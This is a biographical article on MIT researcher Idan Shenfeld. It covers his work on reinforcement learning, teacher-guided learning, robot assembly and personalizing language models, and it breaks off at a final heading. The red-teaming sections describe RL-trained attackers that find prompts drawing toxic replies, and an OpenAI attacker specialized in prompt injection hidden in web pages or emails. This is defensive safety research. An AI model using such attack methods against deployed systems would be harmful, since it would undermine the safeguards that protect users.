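# Idan Shenfeld: education, career and research

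## Education, military service and industry work, 2013–2022

Idan Shenfeld is a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Shenfeld works on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, and applies it mostly to large language models and sometimes to robots. Shenfeld began a PhD in Pulkit Agrawal's Improbable AI Lab at MIT in September 2022 and was a fourth-year student in June 2026. As of September 2026, Agrawal still listed Shenfeld among the lab's graduate students.

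Nearly all the public information about Shenfeld's years before MIT comes from Shenfeld, chiefly from a 2023 CV. According to the CV, Shenfeld's career began in May 2013 in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the American National Security Agency. Shenfeld first worked as a data analyst and built a classification model to identify valuable parts of a network. From July 2015 to October 2017, Shenfeld ran a department of four teams and about 40 people, and left as a first lieutenant. Shenfeld then spent a year at a Samsung research lab for flash storage, working to put machine learning into storage controllers, the components that manage reading and writing on a drive, and to combine classical error-correcting codes with neural networks.

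Shenfeld then took a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the Technion in Israel, finishing in three years instead of the usual four and graduating in the class of 2021. (Shenfeld's entry on the Technion's excellence-programme site is headed "Computer Science", but the CV, which is more specific, gives computer engineering.) As an undergraduate, Shenfeld did research on geometric learning with Professor Ron Kimmel and on reinforcement learning with Professor Aviv Tamar. The work with Tamar led to a paper in 2021, while the CV lists no paper with Kimmel.

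### The car and the wall

The source of a learner's training data is central to that paper and to much of what Shenfeld has published since. In Deep Learning with Yacine's video interview *Why Self-Distillation Is Taking Over LLM Post-Training* (April 2026), Shenfeld used the example of a self-driving car to explain why the source matters. The interview was mainly about self-distillation, a later line of Shenfeld's research.

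Consider a car that learns to drive around a loop of road from recordings of an expert who always keeps to the middle. The car's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, such as braking or steering slightly left. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to copy the expert's actions. The copy is imperfect, so the car eventually drifts towards the wall. The expert never drove there, so the recordings don't show how to get away from it, and the policy's next action is close to a guess.

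Small error rates add up quickly here. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy makes a mistake on one step in a hundred. It then gets through 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). The first mistake may also put it in a situation where it makes mistakes much more often. A 99% score on the expert's own recordings is therefore a poor guide to how a full lap will go.

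*On-policy learning* closes the gap by letting the learner drive. The car goes where its current policy takes it, wall included, and gets feedback on the situations it actually reaches. An expert can supply the feedback by naming the right action afterwards. That is the idea of DAgger, a robotics method that Shenfeld cited for the classic result that on-policy learning performs better. The feedback can also be a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well and low after a crash. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy π with the highest expected total

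$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots \big]$$

where r_1 is the reward for the first action, r_2 the reward for the second and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The price of learning this way is that somebody has to let the car drive badly for a while.

The same terms apply to a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The prompt and the text so far are the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. *Post-training* means all the training after the first large-scale training on text. One common kind, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), is imitation learning, because it trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. During SFT the model always predicts the next token of a good answer from that answer's earlier tokens, but in use it has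 to continue its own text, including any oddities. Shenfeld granted that the car is an extreme case, but held that the same mismatch arises whenever a model makes a sequence of decisions. In RL the model writes its own answers, and a checker or a judge scores them.

Researchers often measure the distance between two policies by *KL divergence*. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs y it is

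$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the order of P and Q, because it averages over whichever distribution comes first. If P gives two outputs probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 in the order P, Q and about 0.37 in the order Q, P. SFT on an expert's answers in effect lowers the divergence with the expert first, so places where the expert never goes have no weight in the average. With the learner first, the average runs over what the learner itself does, so the wall affects the divergence.

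### Learning from other agents' logs

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with cases in which the learner can't act in its environment at all during training because collecting data is too expensive, as it often is in robotics and health care. Ron Dorfman, also at the Technion, is the first author, with Shenfeld second and Tamar last. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. An early version by the same three researchers, *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), already contained the main argument.

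*Meta-RL* trains an agent on many related tasks, rather than one as in ordinary RL, so that it can adapt quickly to a new task from the same family. Each task is a Markov decision process (MDP). All the tasks share the same states and actions, but their reward functions and transition functions (which state follows which action) may differ. *Offline* meta-RL trains only on stored data, in this case the complete training logs of multiple ordinary RL agents that each learned one task. The meta-agent acts only after training, in a task that none of those agents faced.

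In the paper's running example, a point robot has to find a goal somewhere on a semi-circle, and it earns a reward only when it is close to the goal. Each agent in the logs learned where its own goal was and then went straight to it. The meta-agent isn't given the new goal's location, so it should sweep along the arc until it finds the reward, then go directly to that spot in the next episode. The logged agents, once trained, had no reason to sweep, so copying them won't produce this behaviour.

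Dorfman and colleagues get it by having the agent keep a *belief*: a probability for each possible task, given everything the agent has seen so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief b after every step,

$$b_{t+1}(R,P) \;\propto\; \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, R, P)\; b_t(R,P)$$

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t the action taken there, r_{t+1} the reward that follows, and R and P are a candidate task's reward and transition functions. The policy then takes both the state and the belief as its input. The best policy of this kind explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, since a step that narrows down the belief can pay off later. A popular shortcut called Thompson sampling picks one task at random from the belief and acts as if the guess were right. On the semi-circle, that means heading for one candidate goal per episode and never sweeping.

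Exact beliefs are impractical to compute in most problems, so Dorfman and colleagues use a neural network from VariBAD, an earlier method by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues. The network takes the history as input and outputs an approximate belief. VariBAD learns on-policy, which is impossible in the offline setting. Instead, they run the network on every stored trajectory, add the resulting belief to each state, and use the enlarged data to train a standard *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions another policy chose. They prove that the rewards and transitions are correct on average, provided that the logs contain whole trajectories.

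Another difficulty is *MDP ambiguity*. In the paper's definition, data are ambiguous if one MDP, combined with two different policies, could have produced the logs of two different tasks. Suppose that one log shows an agent walking to a blue circle and finding a reward, and another shows an agent walking to a yellow circle and finding a reward. These may be two tasks with one reward each, or a single task with rewards in both places, in which the two agents walked different ways. Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't help to distinguish between these possibilities.

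On the semi-circle, an agent trained without a remedy for the ambiguity inferred that the goal was at whichever point of the arc it reached first. This is a fair inference from the logs, in which trained agents went to a place and found a reward there. The agent has too few examples of a plausible spot that turned out to be empty, much as the car has no examples of what to do near the wall. Online meta-RL can avoid the problem because the agent can visit a spot to check it. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary offline RL, where there is only one task to identify.

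According to a second proof, the data need to overlap. For every pair of tasks, the logs of both should include at least one state and action where the tasks differ. One way to get this overlap is *policy replaying*, which collects data for each task by repeatedly picking one of the trained agents at random and running it in that task. For example, an agent that learned to reach a goal at spot 3 also visits spot 3 in the task whose goal is at 7, and gets no reward there. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and the reward functions are available, *reward relabelling* achieves the same without any new data. It takes a stored trajectory from one task and fills in the rewards that it would have earned in another. The whole method is called BOReL.

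*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a general criticism of methods that train offline and adapt online: they add assumptions about how the data was produced, which strictly speaking breaks the offline premise and limits their use. Policy replaying is open to this criticism. Dorfman and colleagues admit that it can't repair existing logs, and offer it as a guideline for people who have yet to collect their data. Reward relabelling does work on existing logs. They call its assumption mild because whoever sets the task normally writes the reward function. That is reasonable for a robot with a programmed goal, but less so where a person has to judge each outcome.

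The experiments cover seven simulated problems, including a small grid, the semi-circle, the same search done by a four-legged "ant", and a round room with one hidden exit. The score is the average reward in the first few episodes on new tasks, usually two, where good exploration matters most. BOReL clearly beat the methods based on Thompson sampling, including PEARL, which could collect new data online. As the theory predicts, its agents swept the arc in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. In the four problems where trained agents visit different places that reveal the task, results were poor without replaying or relabelling. In the other three, where differences between tasks show up almost everywhere, these remedies had little effect. This split is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the theory predicts which problems should need the remedies.

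The published version added a more limited comparison with a competing offline method, MBML, trained on the same data. MBML's code could not handle two of the seven problems, and Dorfman and colleagues could not get reasonable results from it on the hidden exit or, with policy replaying, on a navigation task with wind. All the figures are averages over only three training runs.

A last test, with the ant, varied the starting positions in the logged data. BOReL's average return was 171.8 when the logged agents had started from positions all over the area, but 99.2 when they had always started from one fixed point. Using a stronger offline algorithm, CQL, raised these scores only to 176.0 and 112.4. Varied data improved returns far more than the better algorithm did, though even the agents trained on the poorest data learned to search.

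### General Motors and the decision to leave industry

Shenfeld kept working with Tamar after the degree, and Tamar co-authored TGRL, a 2023 paper from Shenfeld's time at MIT. Before MIT, Shenfeld returned to industry as an applied researcher on General Motors' autonomous-vehicle project from August 2021 to September 2022. According to the CV, Shenfeld worked in the perception group, detecting obstacles, marking out the road in images and combining data from different sensors. In the 2026 interview, Shenfeld instead recalled applying reinforcement learning to traffic with other drivers and pedestrians. Shenfeld may have done both, but the CV is more detailed and dates from much nearer the time.

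Asked on Deep Learning with Yacine how industry work differs from research, Shenfeld said that performance matters most in a product and "understanding is just a tool to get the right performance." Cleaning a data set often improves a system more than any new idea does, so an engineer has to do the dull work first and resist whatever is merely new or fun. A researcher with no particular application in mind can instead contribute new knowledge, which Shenfeld gave as one reason for leaving industry for a PhD. Shenfeld also said that having the best score on a benchmark was not a concern, since a bigger model will always come along and beat it.

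## First years at MIT: teacher-guided learning, robots and red teaming, 2022–2024

The Improbable AI Lab is mainly a robotics lab. Agrawal, Shenfeld's adviser, wants to build machines that can move around and handle objects as well as people do. Agrawal calls the field "computational sensorimotor learning", which covers perception, control, hardware design and RL. The lab's name refers to a larger goal, general artificial intelligence, which Agrawal calls unthinkable "but not impossible in our lifetime."

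Agrawal's publication list shows that the lab first used language models for planning. In 2023 Anurag Ajay and colleagues combined several existing large models into a planner, and in 2024 Meenal Parakh and colleagues used a language model to plan a robot's tasks. From 2024 the lab also studied language models themselves. Agrawal gives no reason for the move on his page, but the lab had spent years training policies with rewards, and those methods carry over easily because a language model is also a policy.

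Zhang-Wei Hong, another graduate student in the lab, worked with Shenfeld on teacher-guided learning and then on red teaming. The two won a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship in 2024. In 2022 Hong, Eric Chen and others had published a method for balancing a bonus for curiosity against the reward for the task. Hong's two papers with Shenfeld address versions of the same problem, in which a learner has more than one objective and nobody knows in advance how to weight them.

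### A teacher with extra information

A robot that trains in a simulator can have an excellent teacher, because the simulator provides the exact position of every object, but the robot itself will have only its own sensors. In *TGRL* (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning), Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied what goes wrong when a student copies such a teacher. The paper appeared at ICML, another major machine-learning conference.

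One of their examples is a small maze called Tiger Door. One cell is the goal and another is a trap, and the two swap places at random between episodes. The teacher sees which is which and goes straight to the goal. The student can't see this, but it can touch a button that reveals it. The teacher never touches the button, so a student that only copies the teacher never learns to touch it. At the last fork, the teacher turns left or right depending on where the goal is. Since the student can't see the goal, it learns the average of the two turns and reaches the goal half the time.

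The logs in Shenfeld's Technion paper similarly lacked examples of searching. On-policy learning doesn't add such examples in Tiger Door. The teacher can provide its own best action wherever the student ends up, but that action is never to gather information, because the teacher already has it. A weak teacher causes a different problem, because a student that only copies isn't rewarded for doing better than the teacher.

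Rewards can correct both faults, but learning from rewards alone is slow. TGRL therefore combines them with imitation in a single objective, a form that earlier researchers had also used:

$$J_{R+I}(\pi,\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\big(r_t-\alpha H_t(\pi\,|\,\bar\pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the student's policy, π̄ is the teacher's, and r_t and γ are the reward and the discount as before. H_t is the cross-entropy between student and teacher at step t, a penalty that is large when the student tends to choose actions the teacher would rarely choose. The number α sets how much imitation counts. For every task, researchers usually picked it by repeating the whole training run with different values. Even the best fixed value may be wrong for part of the run, because a student tends to need less help as it improves.

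TGRL adjusts the weight during training. It trains a second student, π_R, whose objective is the reward alone, and requires the first student to do at least as well on the task:

$$\max_{\pi\,:\;J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R)\,\ge\,0}\; J_{R+I}(\pi,\alpha)$$

J_R is the expected total reward, without the imitation penalty, and the condition under the max is the requirement on the first student. A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add λ[J_R(π) − J_R(π_R)] to the objective, where λ is a number that is never negative. The task reward then has a weight of 1 + λ and imitation still has a weight of α, so relative to the reward, imitation counts for α/(1 + λ). After each round of training, TGRL updates λ by

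$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda_{\text{old}}-\mu\,\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R)\big]$$

where μ is a step size. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in place of the minus, but the derivation gives a minus.) If the student with the teacher is ahead, λ falls and imitation counts for more. If it is behind, λ rises and imitation counts for less. Shenfeld and colleagues started with α = 3 and λ = 9, which gives imitation a weight of 0.3. If λ fell to 5, the weight would rise to 0.5, and if λ rose to 29, it would drop to 0.1.

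Measuring the difference between the students directly would take many extra episodes, so TGRL estimates it from a shared store of past episodes, half of them from each student. In MIT News' *A more effective way to train machines for uncertain, real-world situations*, Shenfeld recalled that the team took some time to realize that "we should not train the two students independently." If the reward-only student learns nothing, the other student beats it easily and the constraint has no effect. The shared store lets the reward-only student learn from episodes in which the teacher helped, so only its objective is independent of the teacher.

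A lava maze shows why a student may need both the teacher's guidance and the reward. The student starts in the top-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner, and fails if it steps on lava. The teacher has the whole map and follows the shortest path, while the student sees only a five-by-five patch of cells in front of it. If the patch looks the same in two mazes but the safe route goes left in one and right in the other, a student that copies the teacher learns to split its choices between left and right. More careful behaviour, such as first moving to where the safe route comes into view, would earn more reward. But a beginner hardly ever reaches the far corner to earn that reward, and ordinary RL succeeded in 0% of episodes. The teacher's guidance gets the student far enough to learn from the reward.

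Shenfeld and colleagues tested TGRL with teachers of different skill levels. In the lava maze, the student succeeded 100% of the time with a perfect teacher, 97% with a teacher that succeeded 80% of the time, and 65% with one that succeeded 40% of the time. In Tiger Door, where the reward is easier to find, the student reached 100% with all three teachers.

Methods that needed tuning had an advantage in the comparison, because they used the best of eight settings for each task, while TGRL used the same settings on every task. One of them, COSIL, did about as well as TGRL on three tasks out of four, but its average over all eight settings was much lower. Another, ADVISOR, relies on the reward only when the student can't follow the teacher. In Tiger Door, the switch to the reward comes too late, because the student can follow the teacher until it has passed the turning for the button.

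The hardest test used a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a given angle. The teacher received the pen's exact position and speed. The student had only touch sensors on the palm and fingers and a sense of the hand's posture, so it had to feel along the pen to work out how the pen was positioned. Over 1,000 random starting positions and goals, RL alone succeeded 47% of the time and pure imitation 54%. TGRL reached 73%, close to the teacher's 78%. It also beat versions that kept the weight on imitation fixed, whereas TGRL's weight started high and fell as the student improved.

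Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington told MIT News that the method seemed robust across settings and tasks, but that the results were "largely in simulation." All the paper's experiments were in fact simulated. Gupta was not involved in the work, though Agrawal's publication list includes several other papers the two wrote together. Shenfeld and colleagues named two further weaknesses. A student that must move far from the teacher's behavior may get worse before it gets better, so it may never make the change. And if the reward-only student fails to learn despite the shared store, comparing the two students gives no useful signal.

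According to the paper's statement of contributions, Shenfeld identified the problem, developed the algorithm, derived the theory, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Hong helped with debugging and choosing experiments. Tamar, Shenfeld's supervisor at the Technion, helped with the theory, and Agrawal oversaw the project. Shenfeld's later work on self-distillation also uses a teacher with extra information.

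### Robots that assemble furniture

Shenfeld had a smaller part in two papers on robotic assembly, both with Lars Ankile as first author and Anthony Simeonov as second. In *JUICER*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) supplemented a small number of human demonstrations with the robot's own successful attempts and artificial examples of how to recover from small errors. Shenfeld contributed discussion and feedback. In *From Imitation to Refinement*, Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2024) froze a policy trained to imitate 50 demonstrations and used RL to train a small second policy that corrects it. Shenfeld led the work on the RL methods used for comparison. The frozen policy sets about a second of movement at a time and cannot react partway through, but the second policy, which learns on-policy, adjusts the movement every tenth of a second. In simulation, this raised the success rate at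 attaching a table leg from 54% to 98%. Imitation alone levelled off at about 80%, even with 100,000 demonstrations.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

*Red teaming* means searching for inputs that make a model respond badly, so that its developers can fix the problem. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For language models, human testers usually wrote the prompts. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues automated this by using RL to train a second language model to write prompts for the target model. The reward is a classifier's score of how toxic each reply is.

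Once such a prompt writer finds a few prompts that earn a high reward, it tends to keep producing them, so the developers learn about a handful of faults and miss the rest. TGRL dealt with nearly the opposite problem, in which the student seldom found a reward at all.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from research on exploration in RL, a subject on which Agrawal had co-written a paper in 2017. The remedy is *curiosity*, an extra reward for reaching something new. The paper appeared at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Its full objective is

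$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x|z)+\lambda_1B_1(x)+\lambda_2B_2(x)\Big]$$

The prompt writer π receives an instruction z and writes a prompt x, to which the target model replies with y. R(y) is the toxicity score. The KL term keeps the prompts readable by penalizing π for moving too far from π_ref, an ordinary pre-trained language model. Without this penalty, π might learn to write nonsense that tricks the classifier, according to an article on the work by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that includes Agrawal's group. The next term, an entropy bonus, encourages randomness by giving a higher reward for prompts that π was unlikely to write. The weights β, λ_E, λ_1 and λ_2 set how much each term counts.

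B_1 and B_2 reward novelty by comparing x with all the prompts the model has written during training. B_1 compares wording using the negative of SelfBLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of other texts. B_2 compares meaning using the *embedding* of each prompt, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. B_2 falls as the embedding of x gets closer to those of earlier prompts.

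A model can pick at random from ten stock prompts without ever finding an eleventh. The novelty terms compare each prompt with those the model has already written, so repeating a prompt lowers its reward. If one prompt earns 0.9 for toxicity and another earns 0.7, the second will earn a higher total reward once the model has repeated the first enough times. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the novelty terms increased diversity, while the entropy bonus alone did little. Raising β also made the prompts more varied, but they drew fewer toxic replies.

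They measured diversity among the prompts whose replies passed a given level of toxicity, using SelfBLEU again for overlap in wording and also computing the distances between the prompts' embeddings. The curiosity method scored best on both measures in the first test, where the target was GPT-2, a small model, continuing film reviews. Some improvement was likely because these measures are close to what the novelty terms reward. In tests on two instruction-following models, the curiosity method also found more prompts that worked than the other methods at every level of toxicity, which is a less circular result.

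In their best-known result, Hong and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7b-chat, a Meta model trained with human feedback to avoid toxic answers. Its official toxicity rate on an existing set of test prompts was 0%. They used a GPT-2 model with only 137 million parameters to write prompts and found 196 that drew toxic replies.

But that count depends on the classifier. It gave the four replies printed in the main text probabilities of toxicity from 51% to 94%, though they are stiff refusals that misunderstand harmless questions, and most people would call them unhelpful rather than toxic. The result shows that fixed test prompts can miss replies that the same kind of classifier would flag, but it is weaker evidence that LLaMA2 was dangerous. MIT CSAIL also wrote that the method outperformed human testers, but the paper's main experiments compare it only with other automated methods.

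Hong led the project and the writing, and ran the main experiments. Shenfeld, the second author, helped with the writing and implemented LoRA for the RL training. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to train a large model by freezing its weights and training a small set of added ones. The paper is the earliest on language models under Shenfeld's name in Agrawal's list. In MIT CSAIL's article, Agrawal argued that "manual verification of models is simply not scalable" when companies release and update so many of them.

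The method's main weakness is again the choice of weights. If novelty is weighted too heavily, the model writes prompts that are new but harmless. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments, but warned that other models or tasks might need different ones. They suggested that the balancing method Hong and Chen had published in 2022 might fix this. Its constraint resembles the one in TGRL.

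### Automated red teaming since 2024

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried another way to get variety in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They wrote that earlier methods usually achieved diversity or effectiveness but rarely both. They first generated a varied set of goals for the attacks, then trained a model to achieve them.

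By 2026, OpenAI was using automated red teaming to train its main models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by RL against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. The attacker specializes in *prompt injection*, which hides instructions for an AI agent in material such as a web page or an email. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose Sol version failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds that the attacker was trained less on getting models to break content rules, which is closer to what Hong and colleagues studied.

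OpenAI expects the attacks to stay varied because the attacker has to find new ones as defenders learn to resist the old ones. Its announcement gives success rates but no measure of diversity. A much smaller experiment suggests that defenders that learn aren't always enough to keep attacks varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a single defender in turn and rewarded the attacker only for success. In two of the three runs, the attacks became more varied at first. By the end of training, the attacks kept on average only 62% of their original variety, while their success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. GPT-Red faced many defenders and a far wider range of scenarios, so it may have avoided this loss of variety.

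Rewarding diversity directly is also still difficult. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity reward sometimes made attacks more varied and more successful on new kinds of goals. But it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed, producing very poor attackers.

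## Aligning language models to individual users, 2024–2025

Developers usually post-train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This produces one model for everybody, so a person who likes short answers gets the same chatbot as a person who likes long ones. Training a separate model for each user would typically take thousands of comparisons from that user. Shenfeld's work on this problem began with a method that does not change the language model's weights.

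### Steering a model as it writes

One way to get higher rewards without any training is *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It works well, but every answer costs as much as N. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, moved the choice from whole answers to single tokens. Their method, VAS, uses a separate *value model*, V. Given an unfinished answer, V predicts the reward that the finished answer will earn if the base model writes the rest. VAS then reweights the base model's probabilities:

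$$\pi(a\,|\,s)=\frac{e^{\beta V(s,a)}\,\pi_0(a\,|\,s)}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta V(s,a')}\,\pi_0(a'\,|\,s)}$$

Here s is the prompt and the text so far, a is a candidate for the next token, V(s, a) is the predicted reward after adding a to the text, and π_0 is the base model. The number β sets how strongly the predicted reward counts. Dividing by the sum over all candidates a' makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

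Suppose the reward is for formality, and the base model would start a letter with "Hey" with probability 0.8 and "Dear" with probability 0.2. The value model predicts a final reward of 0.2 after "Hey" and 0.7 after "Dear". With β = 2, the weights are 0.8 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.19 and 0.2 × e^1.4 ≈ 0.81, so the probability of "Dear" rises to about 0.40. With β = 4 it rises to about 0.65, and with β = 0 it stays at the base model's 0.2.

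PPO, the usual RL algorithm for language models, also learns a value model, but it alternates between training the value model and training the policy. Each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other, and Han and colleagues suspected that this was why PPO often does worse than best-of-N. In VAS the base model never changes, so the value model has a fixed target.

Han and colleagues present the formula as the exact solution to maximizing reward under a limit on KL divergence. If the limit applies to whole answers, the formula is only an approximation. Suppose one token leads to a guaranteed reward of 0.5, and another leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. V is 0.5 for both, so VAS treats them alike. The exact solution weights each finished answer by e^{βr}, where r is its reward. At β = 4, this favors the second token by a factor of about 3.8, but the difference nearly disappears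 when β is small.

With GPT-4 as the judge, summaries written with VAS beat PPO's 60% of the time on average. Against best-of-128, VAS won 49% of the time, practically a tie, while using at most a sixth of the computation. In chat dialogues, VAS won 55% of comparisons with DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The dialogue test is less useful for comparing VAS with PPO, because Han and colleagues couldn't get PPO to train stably there, despite trying three codebases and more than 20 settings.

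VAS still takes more computation to run than a fine-tuned model, which doesn't need a value model after training. To limit the computation, VAS evaluates only the k most likely tokens under the base model. Even so, with k = 20 and a value model as large as the base model, VAS needs about 21 times the computation of a fine-tuned model, according to the paper's formula. A smaller value model reduces the computation, with some loss of quality.

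VAS can steer a model whose weights are private. Han and colleagues used it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through an interface that revealed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. On a task that involved using a home-search tool, VAS raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% with an example in the prompt.

VAS can also be adjusted for each user. Raising β for a brevity reward steadily shortened the answers without retraining. Separately trained value models can be combined because the expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their expected values. But someone still has to choose which rewards to offer and work out how much weight each user would give them.

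The paper and Agrawal's page list Seungwook Han, another graduate student in the lab, as first author, while Shenfeld's publication list puts Shenfeld first. The paper marks them as equal contributors who developed the idea and led the experiments and writing together.

Shenfeld spent the summer of 2024 at Google DeepMind as a student researcher, working on post-training for language models. Shenfeld and Hong shared a Qualcomm fellowship that year for the proposal "Scalable and Automatic Large Language Models Safety Pipeline", which was closer to their red-teaming work. Qualcomm's *2024 North America Program Details* lists them among 16 winning teams.

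### Learning a user's preferences from a few questions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed a way to learn both the rewards and each user's weights from comparisons. Shenfeld and Felix Faltings, also at MIT, contributed equally, and the paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models. The method, PReF, assumes that people's preferences differ along a small number of shared dimensions. The reward of user i for an answer y to a prompt x is

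$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y)$$

where the φ^j are *base rewards* that all users share, and the λ_i^j are the user's own weights. The probability that the user prefers answer y¹ to answer y² is σ(r_i(x,y¹) − r_i(x,y²)), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^{−w}). Equal rewards therefore give a probability of one half.

Suppose there are two base rewards, one for brevity and one for formality. A short, casual answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for formality, and a long, formal one scores 0.3 and 0.8. For a user with a weight of 2 on brevity and 1 on formality, the short answer is worth 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0 and the long one 1.4, so the user picks the short answer with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. For a user with weights of 1 and 3, the short answer is worth 1.5 and the long one 2.7, and the probability falls to about 0.23.

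This question can't reveal everything about the weights. The result depends only on the difference between them, so a user with weights of 3 and 2 would respond just like one with 2 and 1. A better next question would offer one answer that is both shorter and more formal than the other. PReF finds such questions by choosing the pair that maximizes

$$\Delta^{\top}H_t^{-1}\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\phi(x,y^1)-\phi(x,y^2)$$

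The matrix H_t grows in the directions earlier questions have tested, so its inverse is largest in the direction where the user's weights are most uncertain. PReF then generates two answers that differ in that direction. On one data set, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. After estimating the weights, PReF uses a method such as VAS or best-of-N to produce answers that suit the user.

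PReF learns the base rewards from a table of many users' choices between many pairs of answers, and nobody has to name the dimensions in advance. Different users have to judge the same pairs, since otherwise their choices might differ because of the answers they saw rather than their tastes. The logs in Shenfeld's 2021 paper had to overlap for much the same reason. Most public data sets lack this overlap. PRISM, for example, has preferences from about 1,500 people, but its design kept them from judging the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the users and add more judgments.

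In these partly simulated tests, PReF beat a standard reward model trained on all users after only five responses from a new user. It also beat the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for how a chatbot should treat them. Answers based on those instructions won 62% of comparisons with unpersonalized ones, while PReF won 77% after five responses and 80% after ten. VPL, an earlier method that infers a user's preferences with a neural network, did about as well as PReF after five responses but stopped improving after ten.

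In the test with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging, especially as the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the reported comparison is only with GPT-4o's default answers, so changes that nearly everyone likes would also count as wins.

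The assumption of a few shared dimensions lets the method work with so few questions, but it also limits what the method can learn. If no base reward captures a user's dislike of sports metaphors, for example, no number of questions will reveal it. Adding base rewards helps, but each adds a weight to estimate. On PRISM, with 40 responses per user, using more than six base rewards brought little gain. The main simulated data set can't test the assumption properly, because Shenfeld and colleagues built its users from only seven attributes, such as length, and gave each user two traits. The volunteers' choices are better evidence that a few dimensions are useful, though they don't show how much of a person's taste those dimensions miss.

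*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also criticizes this approach for estimating each user's weights without using patterns in other users' preferences. This seems right, because although PReF learns its base rewards from everyone, with little data it pulls a new user's weights towards zero rather than towards those of a typical user. The paper also criticizes the approach for representing the weights as a single point and ignoring the uncertainty. That is only partly fair to PReF, which uses the uncertainty to choose questions but not to write answers. Shenfeld later worked on personalization from ordinary conversations, which doesn't require a questionnaire.

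### Theory and open data

Shenfeld also co-wrote two theory papers on KL-regularized training, in which a model seeks reward while staying close to a reference model. Gholamali Aminian of the Alan Turing Institute was the first author of both. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), later published at NeurIPS under another title, gives the first exact solution for staying close to several reference models at once. The solution combines their probabilities in a weighted geometric mean, so an answer with zero probability under any one of them keeps zero probability. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softer form of best-of-N that picks randomly among the N answers, favoring those with higher scores. With a weak reward model, always picking the top-scoring answer gave worse results at large N because it exploited the reward model's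 mistakes. The softer method reduced this damage. The paper's theory supports this finding only indirectly, since it compares upper bounds on the two methods' losses, not the losses themselves. *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 with Shenfeld among its 20 authors, considers how to openly gather and share people's feedback on language models. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024), which cites it, is a practical effort of this kind, with a plugin that lets people contribute their chats.

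### Rewarding accurate confidence

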